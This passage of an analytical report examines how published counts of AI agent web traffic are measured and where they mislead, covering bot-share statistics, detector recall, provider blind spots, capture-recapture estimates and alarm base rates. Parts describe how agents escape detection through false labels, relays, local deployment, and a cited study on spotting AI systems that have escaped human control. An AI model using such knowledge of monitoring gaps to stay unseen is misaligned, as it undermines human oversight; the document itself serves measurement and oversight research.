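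Browserbase's customer records could show how many of the requests were Perplexity's, but neither Cloudflare nor Perplexity published any. Both had a commercial interest in the answer, since Cloudflare sells bot detection and Perplexity needs access to websites. They also disagreed about what counts as a crawler, which the records could not resolve. Perplexity argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question differs from collecting pages in bulk, and that a site should treat such a request like a visit from the user. A regulator counting "undeclared crawlers" would have to decide whether to include these requests before it could use either company's figures.

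### How disguise and change distort the data

A site that relies on labels miscounts requests that carry false ones. If an agent copies the label of a well-known bot, the site counts the agent's requests as the bot's. If it uses an ordinary browser's label, the site counts it as a person. The second case can happen without any attempt at disguise when an agent runs in a browser on the user's laptop. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) gives Comet as an example.

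Relays, which pass on other parties' requests, can cause agents to be undercounted or overcounted. Many agents can look like one when they share a relay, as Perplexity said had happened to it, while a relay with many addresses can make one agent look like many visitors. Fayolle and colleagues tested Browser Use's cloud service from a single account and received visits from 35 different networks. Counting addresses would have greatly overstated the number of agents, and most of those addresses looked residential.

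These errors don't cancel out in a large sample, because the agents hardest to recognise are the most likely to be missing from the data. A CDN can easily collect labelled examples of agents that declare themselves, or of products it can buy and run. Recall measured on those examples will probably be too high for agents whose operators are trying to hide. Akamai reports that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots on its network. Not all of those scrapers are AI agents, and the figure can include only the ones Akamai recognised.

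Like packet-timing classifiers, these detectors lose accuracy as new versions of agents appear, even when nobody is trying to avoid detection. ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints during Wang and colleagues' study, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. In one of Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, giving the agents a fixed browsing procedure reduced a classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on new recordings raised it to 0.96.

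Retraining all 14 models takes about three seconds, but someone first has to notice that it is needed. The detector gives no signal when it misses an agent. Suppose a detector with 90% recall examines 10,000 agent sessions a day and reports 9,000. If an update halves its recall while the number of sessions doubles, it will still report 9,000, and the operator will see no change. The operator can check recall by running its own agents through the detector, but only for agents that it can obtain and run.

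Publishing a fingerprint in full would let other researchers test it, but would also let the agent's operator see what to alter. Corral and colleagues expected that the behaviour they described would "almost certainly change" once they had published their post. Cloudflare kept most of its method private, which may have kept the detector useful for longer, but readers could not verify the figure that Perplexity disputed.

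## What the published counts of agent traffic measure

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted on X that "bots have now passed human traffic online for the first time". He had expected this in 2027, and said agentic traffic was growing faster than he had predicted. The post drew on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, where the bots' share was about 57.5%.

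Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) defines the number as the share of "HTTP requests to HTML content" that came from bots. An HTML file holds a web page's text and structure, so the figure covers requests for web pages on sites that use Cloudflare. Bots here are anything Cloudflare classifies as automated, including search engine crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a site is working, as well as AI crawlers and agents.

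Some reports turned this into a claim about AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) stated that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4% of all web traffic. That figure counts all bots, not just AI agents, and covers only page requests on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare itself encouraged the confusion between bots and agents. Prince credited agentic traffic in his post, and Weiss and colleagues wrote on the company's blog that "agent traffic" had crossed the 50% threshold, when it was all non-human traffic that had done so.

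### Web pages and all requests

Radar's chart of bots and humans originally counted requests for every kind of file. Cloudflare (2026) added a filter for web pages on 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post. Without the filter, bots made 34.8% of requests in June, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Radar data. Bots made about 57.5% of requests for web pages on the same network that month.

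The gap arises because a person's browser requests images, scripts and fonts along with each page, while a crawler often requests only the HTML. The two figures imply that a bot's request was about 2.5 times as likely as a human's to be for a web page ((57.5 / 42.5) / (34.8 / 65.2) ≈ 2.5). Page requests are arguably closer to what people mean by visits, since a page with many images counts once instead of dozens of times. Neither figure measures how much data was transferred.

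Bots had probably passed humans before June 2026, even in requests for web pages. By Belson's figures, humans made 47% of HTML requests on 2 December 2025, so bots already had a majority. In early June 2025, bots other than Googlebot and AI bots led humans by as much as 25 percentage points. When that lead was largest, humans made at most 37.5% of the requests, which is less than their share a year later. This comparison is uncertain because Cloudflare may have classified the two sets of data differently.

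Prince wrote in replies to his post that the date of the crossover was unclear because the data were "a bit messy", though "clearly on the other side now", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online*. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reported that the bots' share was around 56% and had reached 62% within the previous week.

Critics outside Cloudflare made several of the same points. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah said the ratio came with "a lot of asterisks", because scrapers and search engines have outnumbered human visitors for a long time. She also suspected that Google lowers the human count by serving stored copies of pages. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objected that Prince had presented the HTML figure as a fact about the whole internet, when the same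 dashboard showed that about two thirds of all requests came from humans. The objection to the wording is fair, but the evidence doesn't support the accusation of lying, since the chart stated what it counted.

Other companies give different dates for the crossover. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that the French security company Thales dates it to 2023 and put bots at 53% of traffic in its 2026 report. An analyst she interviewed said there was no standard way to measure bot traffic, because no provider has access to the whole web.

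### Cloudflare's narrower figures

Belson's breakdown gives a better idea of how much bot traffic involves AI. AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, ranging from 2.4% to 6.4%. Googlebot, a mixed-purpose crawler that Belson counted separately, made another 4.5%. "User action" requests, which AI services make to answer a user's question, grew more than 15-fold according to the post's heading and more than 21-fold according to its text. These requests started from a low level, and at one point there were 32 times as many requests from crawling for training.

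Cloudflare's *Shared Dictionaries* (2026) reported that "agentic actors" made just under 10% of all requests in March 2026, up about 60% in a year. A footnote bases this figure on bots' 31.3% share of requests and AI's 29–30% share of bot traffic, which multiply to about 9%. The "agentic actors" figure therefore covers all AI bots, including crawlers that collect training data.

Two months later, Cloudflare's *Investor Day* (2026) presentation showed daily "AI agent requests" rising 1,700% between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026. This can't be the same category as the one that grew by 60% over much the same year. It is probably much narrower, but the slide doesn't define it.

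Even Radar's detailed categories give very different figures for the share of AI traffic that comes from users' requests. TechnologyChecker collected two Radar breakdowns for the same 28 days in May and June 2026. In the breakdown by purpose, user actions made up 2.6% of AI crawling. In the breakdown by type of bot, AI assistants made up 9.0% of bot traffic and all AI-related bots 33.8%, so assistants accounted for about 27% of AI bot traffic. That is about ten times the share in the first breakdown, though both categories are meant to capture pages fetched for a user. A likely reason for the difference is that the two breakdowns cover different lists of bots.

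### Figures from HUMAN, Akamai and Fastly

*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, which sells fraud and bot detection, separates agents from crawlers more clearly. It counts as agentic only systems that navigate sites, fill in forms and carry out transactions. In December 2025, these systems generated 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of all automated traffic. Training crawlers generated 74% of AI-driven traffic, and AI scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products, generated 24%.

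MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN's chief executive as saying that "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. If agents made up 2% of all traffic and 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in the same period, AI-driven traffic would exceed total traffic, which is impossible. He also said that machines generate about half of all the traffic HUMAN sees. Even if all of that machine traffic were AI-driven, a 1.7% share would put agents at about 0.9% of the total. The actual figure is probably much lower, since many of those machines have nothing to do with AI.

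HUMAN's most quoted figure is that agentic traffic grew 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. The report acknowledges that agentic traffic was very low in 2024. Across all of 2025, training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic and scrapers made up 31.9%, which leaves 0.6% for agents.

HUMAN's other two categories, training and scraping, are less reliably separated. ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses to answer questions and support search, together generated 51.3% of AI-driven traffic. That work is scraping by HUMAN's definitions, yet scrapers and agents together make up only 32.5% of the total. HUMAN must therefore have counted some of these bots' traffic, equal to at least 18.8% of all AI-driven traffic, as training.

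Akamai (2026) reported that AI bot traffic had risen more than 300% since the company began tracking it, but that agentic traffic had fallen in nearly every industry since the late-November shopping season. On Cloudflare's network, by contrast, weekly requests from AI agents more than doubled in January 2026, according to Prince's remarks in The National CIO Review's *Cloudflare Reports Strong Security Demand Linked to AI Deployment*. Both reports could be right, because the companies have different customers and may define agents differently.

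However, some of Akamai's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that AI bot traffic grew by 185 million requests a day across all customers, to 1.42 times its earlier level, and by 203 million among the 20 customers with the most such traffic, to 1.25 times. These figures imply starting levels of about 440 million requests a day for all customers and 812 million for the top 20. Twenty customers can't have received more than all customers combined, so at least one of these figures is wrong or covers a different period.

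Fastly, another CDN company, sorts bots into "wanted" and "unwanted". The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) gives Fastly's split for that quarter as 71% human, 25% unwanted bots and 3.56% wanted bots. Fastly's *Threat Insights Report* (2026) gives 51% human, 48% unwanted and 1% wanted. Relative to human traffic, unwanted bots grew about 2.7-fold in a few months, while wanted bots fell by more than half. A surge in scraping could produce this pattern, but so could a stricter test for what counts as wanted. Elsewhere, Fastly describes the unwanted group as "unwanted or unverifiable", which could include agents that a site would welcome if it could identify them.

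AI accounted for 8% of Fastly's wanted bots, or roughly 0.1% of all requests. This is a minimum for AI's share of requests, because the unwanted bots may include far more AI traffic. The table shows what each company counted.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Detection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 57.5% | All bots | Requests for web pages | Early June 2026 | Cloudflare's general bot detection, which combines rules, machine learning and checks in the browser |
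| Cloudflare, 34.8% | All bots | All requests | June 2026 | As above |
| Cloudflare, 4.2% | AI bots except Googlebot | Requests for web pages | January to early December 2025 | Sorting into humans, AI bots, Googlebot and other bots |
| Cloudflare, just under 10% | All AI bots, including crawlers | All requests | March 2026 | Bots' share of requests multiplied by AI's share of bot traffic |
| HUMAN Security, 1.7% | Agents and agentic browsers | AI-driven traffic | December 2025 | Declared identity, behaviour and technical features |
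| Akamai, up more than 300% | AI bots | Their level when tracking began | To the end of 2025 | Akamai's AI bot categories |
| Fastly, 49% | Wanted and unwanted bots | All requests | January 2026 | Sorting into humans, wanted bots and unwanted bots |

### Requests are not agents or tasks

Nearly all these figures count requests. Suppose ten agents doing research make 500 requests each, while 1,000 agents checking a delivery date make two each:

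| | Agents | Requests | Share of agents | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 5,000 | 1% | 71% |
| Delivery checks | 1,000 | 2,000 | 99% | 29% |

If a software update makes the ten research agents check twice as many pages, total requests rise by 71%, even though nobody new has started using an agent. If 1,000 more people start using agents to check deliveries, the number of agents almost doubles, but requests rise by only 29%. Someone who saw only the request totals would think the first change was bigger.

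The number of requests per task is also very uncertain. *Bots Could Outnumber Humans Online by 2027, Says Cloudflare CEO* (da Costa, 2026) reports Prince's illustration that an agent may make 5,000 requests for a shopping task in which a person would visit five sites. If an agent did one of 1,000 such tasks and people did the rest, the agent would account for half the visits (5,000, against 4,995 for people). Sandi Besen of IBM suggested that a research agent might run about 20 searches. With 20 visits instead of 5,000, the agent's share would be 0.4%. Neither number comes from a systematic measurement, but they show that we can infer almost nothing about agents' share of tasks from their share of requests unless we know the number of requests per task.

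A browser can send many requests over one connection, so an operator counting flow records and a CDN counting requests would get different totals for the same flight booking. Request counts also include requests that fail, and a bot that keeps retrying can add many of these. TechnologyChecker reports that 37% of verified crawlers' requests in the third quarter of 2026 got a 4xx error, such as "forbidden" or "not found".

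None of these units corresponds to a fixed number of harmful acts. Trying a stolen card may take one form submission, whereas searching a site for hidden folders, as HUMAN Security observed OpenClaw agents doing, can take thousands of requests. HUMAN also found that 2.3% of agentic activity in 2025 was on checkout pages, and treated this as proof that agents were completing purchases on their own. But a request for a checkout page doesn't show that anyone paid or that the user approved the purchase. The methodology of HUMAN's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) more carefully states that its page categories describe the destination, not the operator's intent.

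### Apparent trends

A company's count can change because it has started to classify existing traffic differently. TechnologyChecker, which saves dated copies of Radar's data, found four likely examples in 2026:

| Date | Change in the data | Likely or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests rose from under 2.5% to 12.7% | Cloudflare probably began to verify Claude-User as Anthropic's |
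| July | The "AI assistant" category disappeared | Cloudflare moved its traffic into "AI crawler" and "page preview" |
| September | Training's share of AI crawling in August changed from 40.15% to 48.25%, and search's from 16.45% to 8.35% | Cloudflare reclassified past data |
| 24 September | Bots' share of all requests rose by about two points in a day | Probably a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated |

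Anthropic's jump also affected other companies' figures, because shares must add up to 100%. Adding that much traffic to the total would lower every other company's share by about a tenth, even if those companies' bots made as many requests as before. OpenAI's share fell from 8.4% to 6.9% that month, and some of that fall may be due to the growth in Anthropic's traffic.

TechnologyChecker suspects a change of rules on 24 September because the rise appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Several Google services also fell in Cloudflare's DNS ranking that day. Cloudflare had posted no explanation on Radar by 1 October.

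A few large operators can move a total just as easily. Three products, Comet, the Claude extension for Chrome and Atlas, made up 87% of the agentic traffic HUMAN Security observed in July 2026. Agentic traffic rose 27% in August, and HUMAN's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) for that month linked the rise to the first appearance of OpenAI's Codex in its data. If Codex made up 21% of August's traffic, the combined traffic from products already in the count would not have grown (27 / 127 ≈ 0.21).

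Rankings of operators depend just as much on where and when traffic is measured. In mid-2025, Meta generated about 52% of AI crawler traffic on Fastly's network and OpenAI 20%. Over the whole year, HUMAN attributed 69% of AI-driven traffic to OpenAI and 16% to Meta. HUMAN's total includes more than crawlers, which explains part of the difference. Arun Kumar, a security researcher at Fastly, told Tech Brew (*Report shows surge in AI bot traffic*, 2025) that Meta's share could be a fluke of the three months studied.

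### The publishers' interests and what outsiders could check

All four companies sell products for managing bots, and Cloudflare also wants to earn money when agents visit websites. Its investor presentation describes a shift from protecting sites against bots to "monetizing trusted automated demand", in which every agent request can become "a metered event". Akamai's post ends with a link to its bot protection products, and HUMAN's reports promote AgenticTrust, its service for controlling agents. Some critics also have commercial interests, including Botcrawl, which published *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* and sells its own bot monitoring.

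The measurements can still be accurate, and nobody else has data on this scale, but the companies have a reason to lead with their most dramatic figures. In one report, agentic traffic rose eightyfold in a year but made up only 0.6% of AI-driven traffic that year.

Bots made most requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, if its classification is roughly right. AI traffic grew in 2025. Cloudflare, HUMAN and Akamai all found an increase, though they used different methods. Agents that operate websites were a small part of the AI traffic HUMAN recognised. These totals aren't enough to work out how many agents there were, how many tasks they carried out or how much harm they did. They also omit agents that the companies failed to recognise and sites that aren't the companies' customers.

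Outsiders could check much more if the companies published a few further details:

| Detail | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A dated list of the products in each category | Whether growth came from adding a product to the count |
| Results under the old and new rules for the same month | How far a change of rules moved the figure |
| Request totals alongside percentages | Whether one operator grew or the others shrank |
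| Growth for a fixed group of customers | Whether the company had simply gained busier customers |
| Sessions alongside requests | Whether there were more visits or each visit involved more requests |
| Error rates on known agents and people | How much of the total may be misclassified |

Cloudflare comes closest to letting outsiders check its counts, because anyone can download Radar's data and compare it with an earlier copy, as TechnologyChecker did. But when Cloudflare reclassifies past traffic, Radar replaces the old values, so someone who has not kept a copy can't see what changed.

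## Which agents each provider misses

A network provider can count only the agents whose traffic reaches it. Its coverage is the share of all relevant agent activity that it sees. Low coverage does little harm if the gaps are random, because a provider that saw a random tenth of all agents could multiply its count by ten to estimate the total. But if some kinds of agent are more likely than others to send traffic through the provider, its count has selection bias, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

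Suppose 200,000 agents run in the cloud and 800,000 run on people's own computers. A provider that sees half of the cloud agents but only 5% of the local ones would count 100,000 cloud agents and 40,000 local agents. It would conclude that 29% of agents run locally, when the true share is 80%. The usual formula for random samples would give this estimate a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Collecting more data in the same way would shrink that margin but not the 51-point error.

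The number of sites an agent visits also affects its chance of appearing in a CDN's data. If one site in five uses the CDN, and the agent chooses sites without regard to this, visits to k sites will include at least one of the CDN's customers with probability 1 − 0.8^k.

| Sites the agent visits | Chance that the CDN sees it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 70 | over 99.9% |

The research agents that Jeong and colleagues studied visited around 70 domains per question, so the CDN would see almost all of these agents. It would miss four out of five agents that tried a stolen password on a single site. In principle, it could correct for this by giving more weight to agents that visit few sites, but it sees only visits to its own customers, so it doesn't know how many sites an agent visited in total.

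Paxson (2004) gives an older example of the same problem in *Strategies for Sound Internet Measurement*. Researchers can work out the size of a connection from the packets that open and close it, but this method leaves out the largest connections, which are often already open when a recording starts or still open when it ends. A network operator that counted only complete agent sessions in a one-hour recording would likewise miss agents that work all day.

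### Who is missing at each vantage point

| Provider | Agents missing from its data |
|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Agents on devices that use another resolver, including most cloud agents |
| Network operator | Agents on other networks, and traffic that stays inside one cloud company's data centres |
| CDN | Agents that visit only sites outside its customer base |
| Model service | Agents that use another company's model or run a model on their own hardware |

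*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers which of these gaps matter most for detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. It is based on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available information. The paper concludes that traffic to model services is the most reliable place to look, because a few cloud companies run the most capable models.

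That conclusion depends on how people deploy their agents. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish cloud-hosted agents, agents built into online software, hybrids, and fully local agents. An agent built into an online accounting program may use only data the program already holds, so the user's internet provider sees only her connection to the program. A fully local agent makes no outside model calls, so if it only edits files on the same computer, none of the four providers in the table can detect it. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders will be able to detect less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

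### Lessons from website rankings

Internet researchers met these problems when they used lists of popular websites to represent the web. Scheitle, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2018), in *A Long Way to the Top*, found that 69 of 687 networking papers published in 2017 used such a list. They compared three lists, each with a million names:

| List | What it measured | Names that dropped out each day |
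|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Visits, mainly from browser extensions | 21,000, rising to 483,000 after January 2018 |
| Cisco Umbrella | Lookups through the OpenDNS resolver | 118,000 |
| Majestic | Links that a crawler found between sites | 6,000 |

On average, only 99,000 domains appeared on all three lists. Only 47 domains were in the top 1,000 of all three. Alexa's list suddenly became unstable without any announcement from the company, which did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The researchers suspect Alexa had begun averaging its data over a shorter period.

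Much of the disagreement came from differences in what each company could observe. Of the names that appeared only in Umbrella's top 1,000, 39% matched traffic from mobile apps and 20% were on a blocklist of advertising and tracking domains. Devices look up such names constantly, even though people rarely type them into a browser. About 11.5% of the names on Umbrella's full list didn't exist, and they made the list partly because outdated or badly configured software kept looking them up.

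Scheitle and colleagues also compared the lists with about 157 million domains ending in .com, .net or .org. Only 1.3% of these domains showed signs of using a CDN, compared with 2.6% to 10.1% of domains on the million-name lists and 27% to 36% of the top 1,000. CDNs therefore see much more of what happens on popular sites than on obscure ones. An agent that searches small forums for stolen data would be less likely to appear in CDN records than one that shops at large stores.

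These comparisons showed that the lists disagreed, but not which was most accurate. In *Toppling Top Lists*, Ruth, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the accuracy of seven public lists against Cloudflare's request logs from February 2022. They ranked Cloudflare's customers by seven measures, including total requests, requests for a site's home page, and the number of different client addresses. They then removed the sites that Cloudflare didn't serve from each public list and compared what remained with an equal number of Cloudflare's top sites.

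The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one of them, so two lists of 100 sites with 90 in common score 90 / 110 = 0.82.

| Compared with Cloudflare's seven measures | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Chrome User Experience Report, from pages loaded in Google's browser | 0.23–0.43 |
| Cisco Umbrella | 0.17–0.29 |
| Alexa | 0.13–0.19 |
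| Majestic | 0.13–0.15 |
| Secrank, from a Chinese DNS resolver | 0.08–0.11 |
| Cloudflare's measures compared with one another | 0.28–0.82 |

The last row shows that the choice of measure matters even within one company's logs. The top lists ranked by all requests and by home-page requests had an index of only 0.28. But all seven measures ranked the public lists in the same order of accuracy, with the Chrome list first.

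The errors followed patterns. An adult site's odds of appearing on Alexa's list were about a quarter of another site's, probably because people often visit such sites in private browsing mode, which turns off browser extensions by default. The lists other than Chrome's matched desktop browsing better than mobile browsing and matched browsing in Japan poorly. The researchers could not test Chrome's list in this way.

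Combining sources did not remove these biases. *Tranco* (2018) found that existing lists were trivial to manipulate and offered a ranking designed to resist this by averaging Alexa, Umbrella and Majestic over 30 days. Ruth and colleagues found that it still underrepresented adult and gambling sites, as all three of its sources did. Pooling several providers' data on agents could similarly give a steadier figure but still leave out the agents that all of them tend to miss.

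Cloudflare's logs are also an imperfect measure. Ruth and colleagues estimated that Cloudflare handled about 10% of web traffic and noted that none of the ten most popular sites used it. Its apparent coverage depended on the list of sites. Cloudflare served 24% of the top 1,000 sites on Chrome's list, 2% on Umbrella's and 0.6% on Secrank's. Nobody has even a rough list of all AI agents, so a provider can't say what share of them it covers.

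Newer website rankings rely more on passive DNS data. Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) caution in *Evaluating the impact of design decisions on passive DNS-based domain rankings* that researchers still poorly understand how well such data measure a website's popularity.

### Addresses, agents and places

A provider that counts agents by IP address can undercount them, because a whole household can share one address. Some internet providers also put many households behind a single address to conserve addresses, so a hundred customers' agents could look like one busy machine.

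One agent can also appear under many addresses, because internet providers often reassign them. *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) describes a study by Moura and colleagues that repeatedly probed a million addresses belonging to one provider. Only 15% were in use at any one time, but 75% appeared to be in use at some point during the study. Counting every address seen would therefore have overstated simultaneous use fivefold. This error can grow as a provider collects addresses over a longer period.

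Relays can also mislead an observer about which machine is at the other end of a connection. Paxson recounts that the researcher Mark Allman measured a complete exchange with a distant computer at only 10 milliseconds, although a signal needed about 100 milliseconds to reach it. Allman later discovered that the computer had been switched off. A hidden proxy nearby had answered in its place. A rented cloud browser similarly hides the user's location from a CDN.

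Maps of bot traffic therefore show where the machines are. PPC Land reported in August 2026 that Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data, had used Cloudflare Radar to attribute 53.5% of the world's bot traffic to the United States. The Netherlands accounted for 5.6% and India for 3.5%, although India has about 80 times as many people as the Netherlands.

About 27% of US bot traffic came from Virginia, which has an unusually large concentration of data centres. That is about 14% of the world total (0.27 × 0.535), or four times India's share. If someone in Mumbai asked a cloud agent to book a flight and its browser ran in Virginia, the request would count as American. An Indian regulator relying on such a map would underestimate how much people in India use cloud agents.

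Decodo also used its own customers' traffic to show which industries bots visit. Travel accounted for about 0.4% of requests and finance for 0.1%. As PPC Land points out, these customers pay Decodo to help them collect data, so the figures reflect what the customers want to collect. The figures are poor evidence of how often agents in general book flights or use banks.

### Estimating how many agents nobody saw

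If two providers could compare records, they could estimate how many agents both had missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the first provider sees n1 = 4,000 agents, the second sees n2 = 5,000, and m = 1,000 appear in both sets. The first provider has then seen 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%, of the second provider's agents. If it has also seen 20% of all agents, its 4,000 must be a fifth of the total:

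N = n1 × n2 / m = 4,000 × 5,000 / 1,000 = 20,000

Together the two providers saw 8,000 different agents, which would leave 12,000 that neither saw.

The formula assumes that both providers sample the same population, that every agent is equally likely to appear, that being in one provider's data doesn't affect an agent's chance of being in the other's, and that the providers can match their records correctly. Agents would probably violate all of these assumptions. Cloud agents that visit hundreds of sites are likely to appear in both providers' data, while quiet local agents may appear in neither. In the next example, the true total is still 20,000:

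| | Conspicuous agents | Quiet agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| First provider sees | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Second provider sees | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Both see | 2,400 | 67 | 2,467 |

The formula now gives 4,000 × 5,000 / 2,467, or about 8,100 agents, which is less than half the true number. The overlap is large because both providers see the same conspicuous agents, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many agents remain unseen. Applying the formula to each group separately would give roughly the right answer, but the providers would first have to know which agents belonged to which group.

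The formula can also overestimate the total. A laptop set to use one DNS resolver seldom uses a competitor's, so two resolvers may have very few agents in common even if together they see nearly all of them. The small overlap would then make the estimate far too high.

The closest precedent for such an estimate is an estimate of how many internet addresses are in use. In *Capturing Ghosts* (2014), Zander and his colleagues combined server logs, traffic records and "ping scans", which send a message to each address and wait for a reply. They estimated that 1.2 billion IPv4 addresses (the older and shorter kind of IP address) were in use. Their 2017 paper gives a similar estimate for the end of 2014, based on nine sources. Pings alone found 542 million addresses, and all nine sources together found 842 million.

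Zander and colleagues knew that most of their sources were positively correlated, so they used statistical models that estimate the correlations from the overlaps among three or more sources. They tested one such model on seven networks whose operators had told them how many addresses were in use. Its estimates were up to ten times closer to the operators' figures than a count of observed addresses.

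*Beyond Counting* (2016) found 1.2 billion IPv4 addresses in a large CDN's logs for 2015 and described this as agreeing with recent estimates. But a CDN can record only the addresses that contact it, so the true number was probably higher. The total had stopped growing in 2014, so the difference in dates explains little of the gap. Zander and colleagues also thought their estimate was probably too low.

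The choice of sources matters as much as the model. *Beyond Counting* reports that scans missed up to 40% of the hosts that contacted the CDN, and *Lost in Space* (2014) found that passively collected traffic revealed addresses that scans could not. To estimate the number of agents, a CDN would do better to compare its data with a home internet provider's than with another CDN's. Even then, the estimate would exclude any agent whose traffic never passes through either provider's network.

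Agents are harder to match across providers than addresses are. An IPv4 address looks the same in every log, but a resolver might record an agent under a household's address while a CDN records it under a cloud browser's. If the two providers in the first example failed to match half of the 1,000 agents they both saw, the estimate would double to 40,000. If agents using the same address added 500 false matches, the estimate would fall to about 13,300. The providers would also have to agree on whether "an agent" means an installed program, a user's account or a single task.

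Companies are also reluctant to share their records with one another. Zander and colleagues built a system that lets companies count the addresses they have in common without exchanging readable lists. Each company encrypts its own list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which encrypts it again. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code, and the companies can count the matching codes. Encrypting a billion addresses took a little over three days on one processor core, or eight hours with a 10% sample. The system can match agents only if both companies have the same identifier for each one.

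### Testing providers with known agents

Providers can find some errors in the data they already have. Paxson recommends examining extreme or oddly repeated values, checking that figures are consistent, measuring the same thing in several ways, and testing the analysis on artificial data. In one of his datasets, nearly 2,000 connections arrived almost exactly 180 seconds apart. They came from a computer with a broken modem, not from people as he had assumed. A sudden rise in agent traffic could similarly come from one program stuck in a loop.

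These checks can't show how many agents a provider failed to recognise. For that, researchers need agents whose activity they already know. Scheitle and colleagues did something similar with Umbrella's ranking. They had thousands of small measurement devices around the world look up test domains that they controlled:

| Devices | Lookups per device per day | Total lookups per day | Rank reached |
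|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 199,000 |

In an experiment on Umbrella's list, a test domain with more clients but a tenth of the lookups ranked much higher than another, which showed that Umbrella gave far more weight to the number of clients than to the number of lookups. The test domains dropped off the list within two days of the experiment's end. Researchers could vary the number of test agents and the number of requests separately to check whether a provider's "agent" count follows the number of agents.

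A test of several providers could work like this:

1. Researchers choose the types of agent to compare, such as cloud browsers, local browsers and command-line agents with local models, and give each a fixed set of tasks.
2. They run the agents on their own machines and those of consenting volunteers, using different internet providers and resolvers. The tasks use websites that belong to the researchers or to owners who have agreed to take part, behind several CDNs and behind none.
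3. Software on each machine records the time, addresses and domains of every connection, so the researchers know which runs passed which provider.
4. Each provider agrees to the test but doesn't learn which traffic belongs to it. It runs its usual detector and stores the results.
5. The researchers compare the detector's results with their own records. They include sessions by people and ordinary bots to measure false positives.

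For the last step, they could copy Ruth and colleagues' arrangement with Cloudflare. The researchers wrote the analysis programs, Cloudflare ran them on its own data, and its staff checked the summary results before releasing them. The researchers never saw records of individual customers or visitors.

The results for one provider might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of agent | Test runs | Runs that passed the provider | Runs it recognised | Recall |
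|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | 400 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Local browser | 400 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Local model editing local files | 400 | 0 | 0 | Can't be measured |

Suppose the same provider normally reports 9,000 cloud sessions and 3,000 local sessions a day, with no false positives. Dividing each count by its recall gives 10,000 actual sessions of each kind (9,000 / 0.9 and 3,000 / 0.3). Cloud agents looked three times as common only because they were easier to recognise. The provider could not have corrected for this if it knew only the average recall of 60%.

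Such a test would need many runs. If true recall is 80%, 100 independent runs whose traffic passes through the provider give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 give about 4. Testing four types of agent on five tasks, with 400 such runs of each combination, would take at least 8,000 runs, compared with 3,114 in *ANT*. Repeated runs of one product resemble one another, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The researchers would also have to repeat the test as agents and detectors changed.

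The test measures recall much better than coverage. Half of the browser runs in the table passed through the provider, but only because the researchers chose those networks and websites. To estimate coverage, they would need to know where people's own agents go, perhaps from a panel of volunteers who let software log their agents' connections. The panel could have the same weakness as Alexa's browser extensions, since volunteers might pause the logging for sensitive tasks. People who use agents for fraud would be unlikely to join.

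## Detecting incidents from network data

Testing a detector on known agents can show how many it misses. Anyone using it to look for harmful incidents also needs to know how many of its alarms will be false, which depends mostly on how rare the incidents are. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them belong to intrusions. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records still raises about 10 false alarms a day, so about a third of its alarms are false.

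### Ten million sessions a day

The same arithmetic applies to agents. In the misuse test by Li and colleagues, the Deep Fingerprinting method had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. Suppose an operator used it on 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 were malicious:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 85 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 110,000 |

About one in 1,300 of the alarms would be real. If an analyst needed five minutes to check each alarm, one day's alarms would take about 1,150 analysts an eight-hour shift.

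For recall r, false positive rate f and base rate p, the general formula is:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

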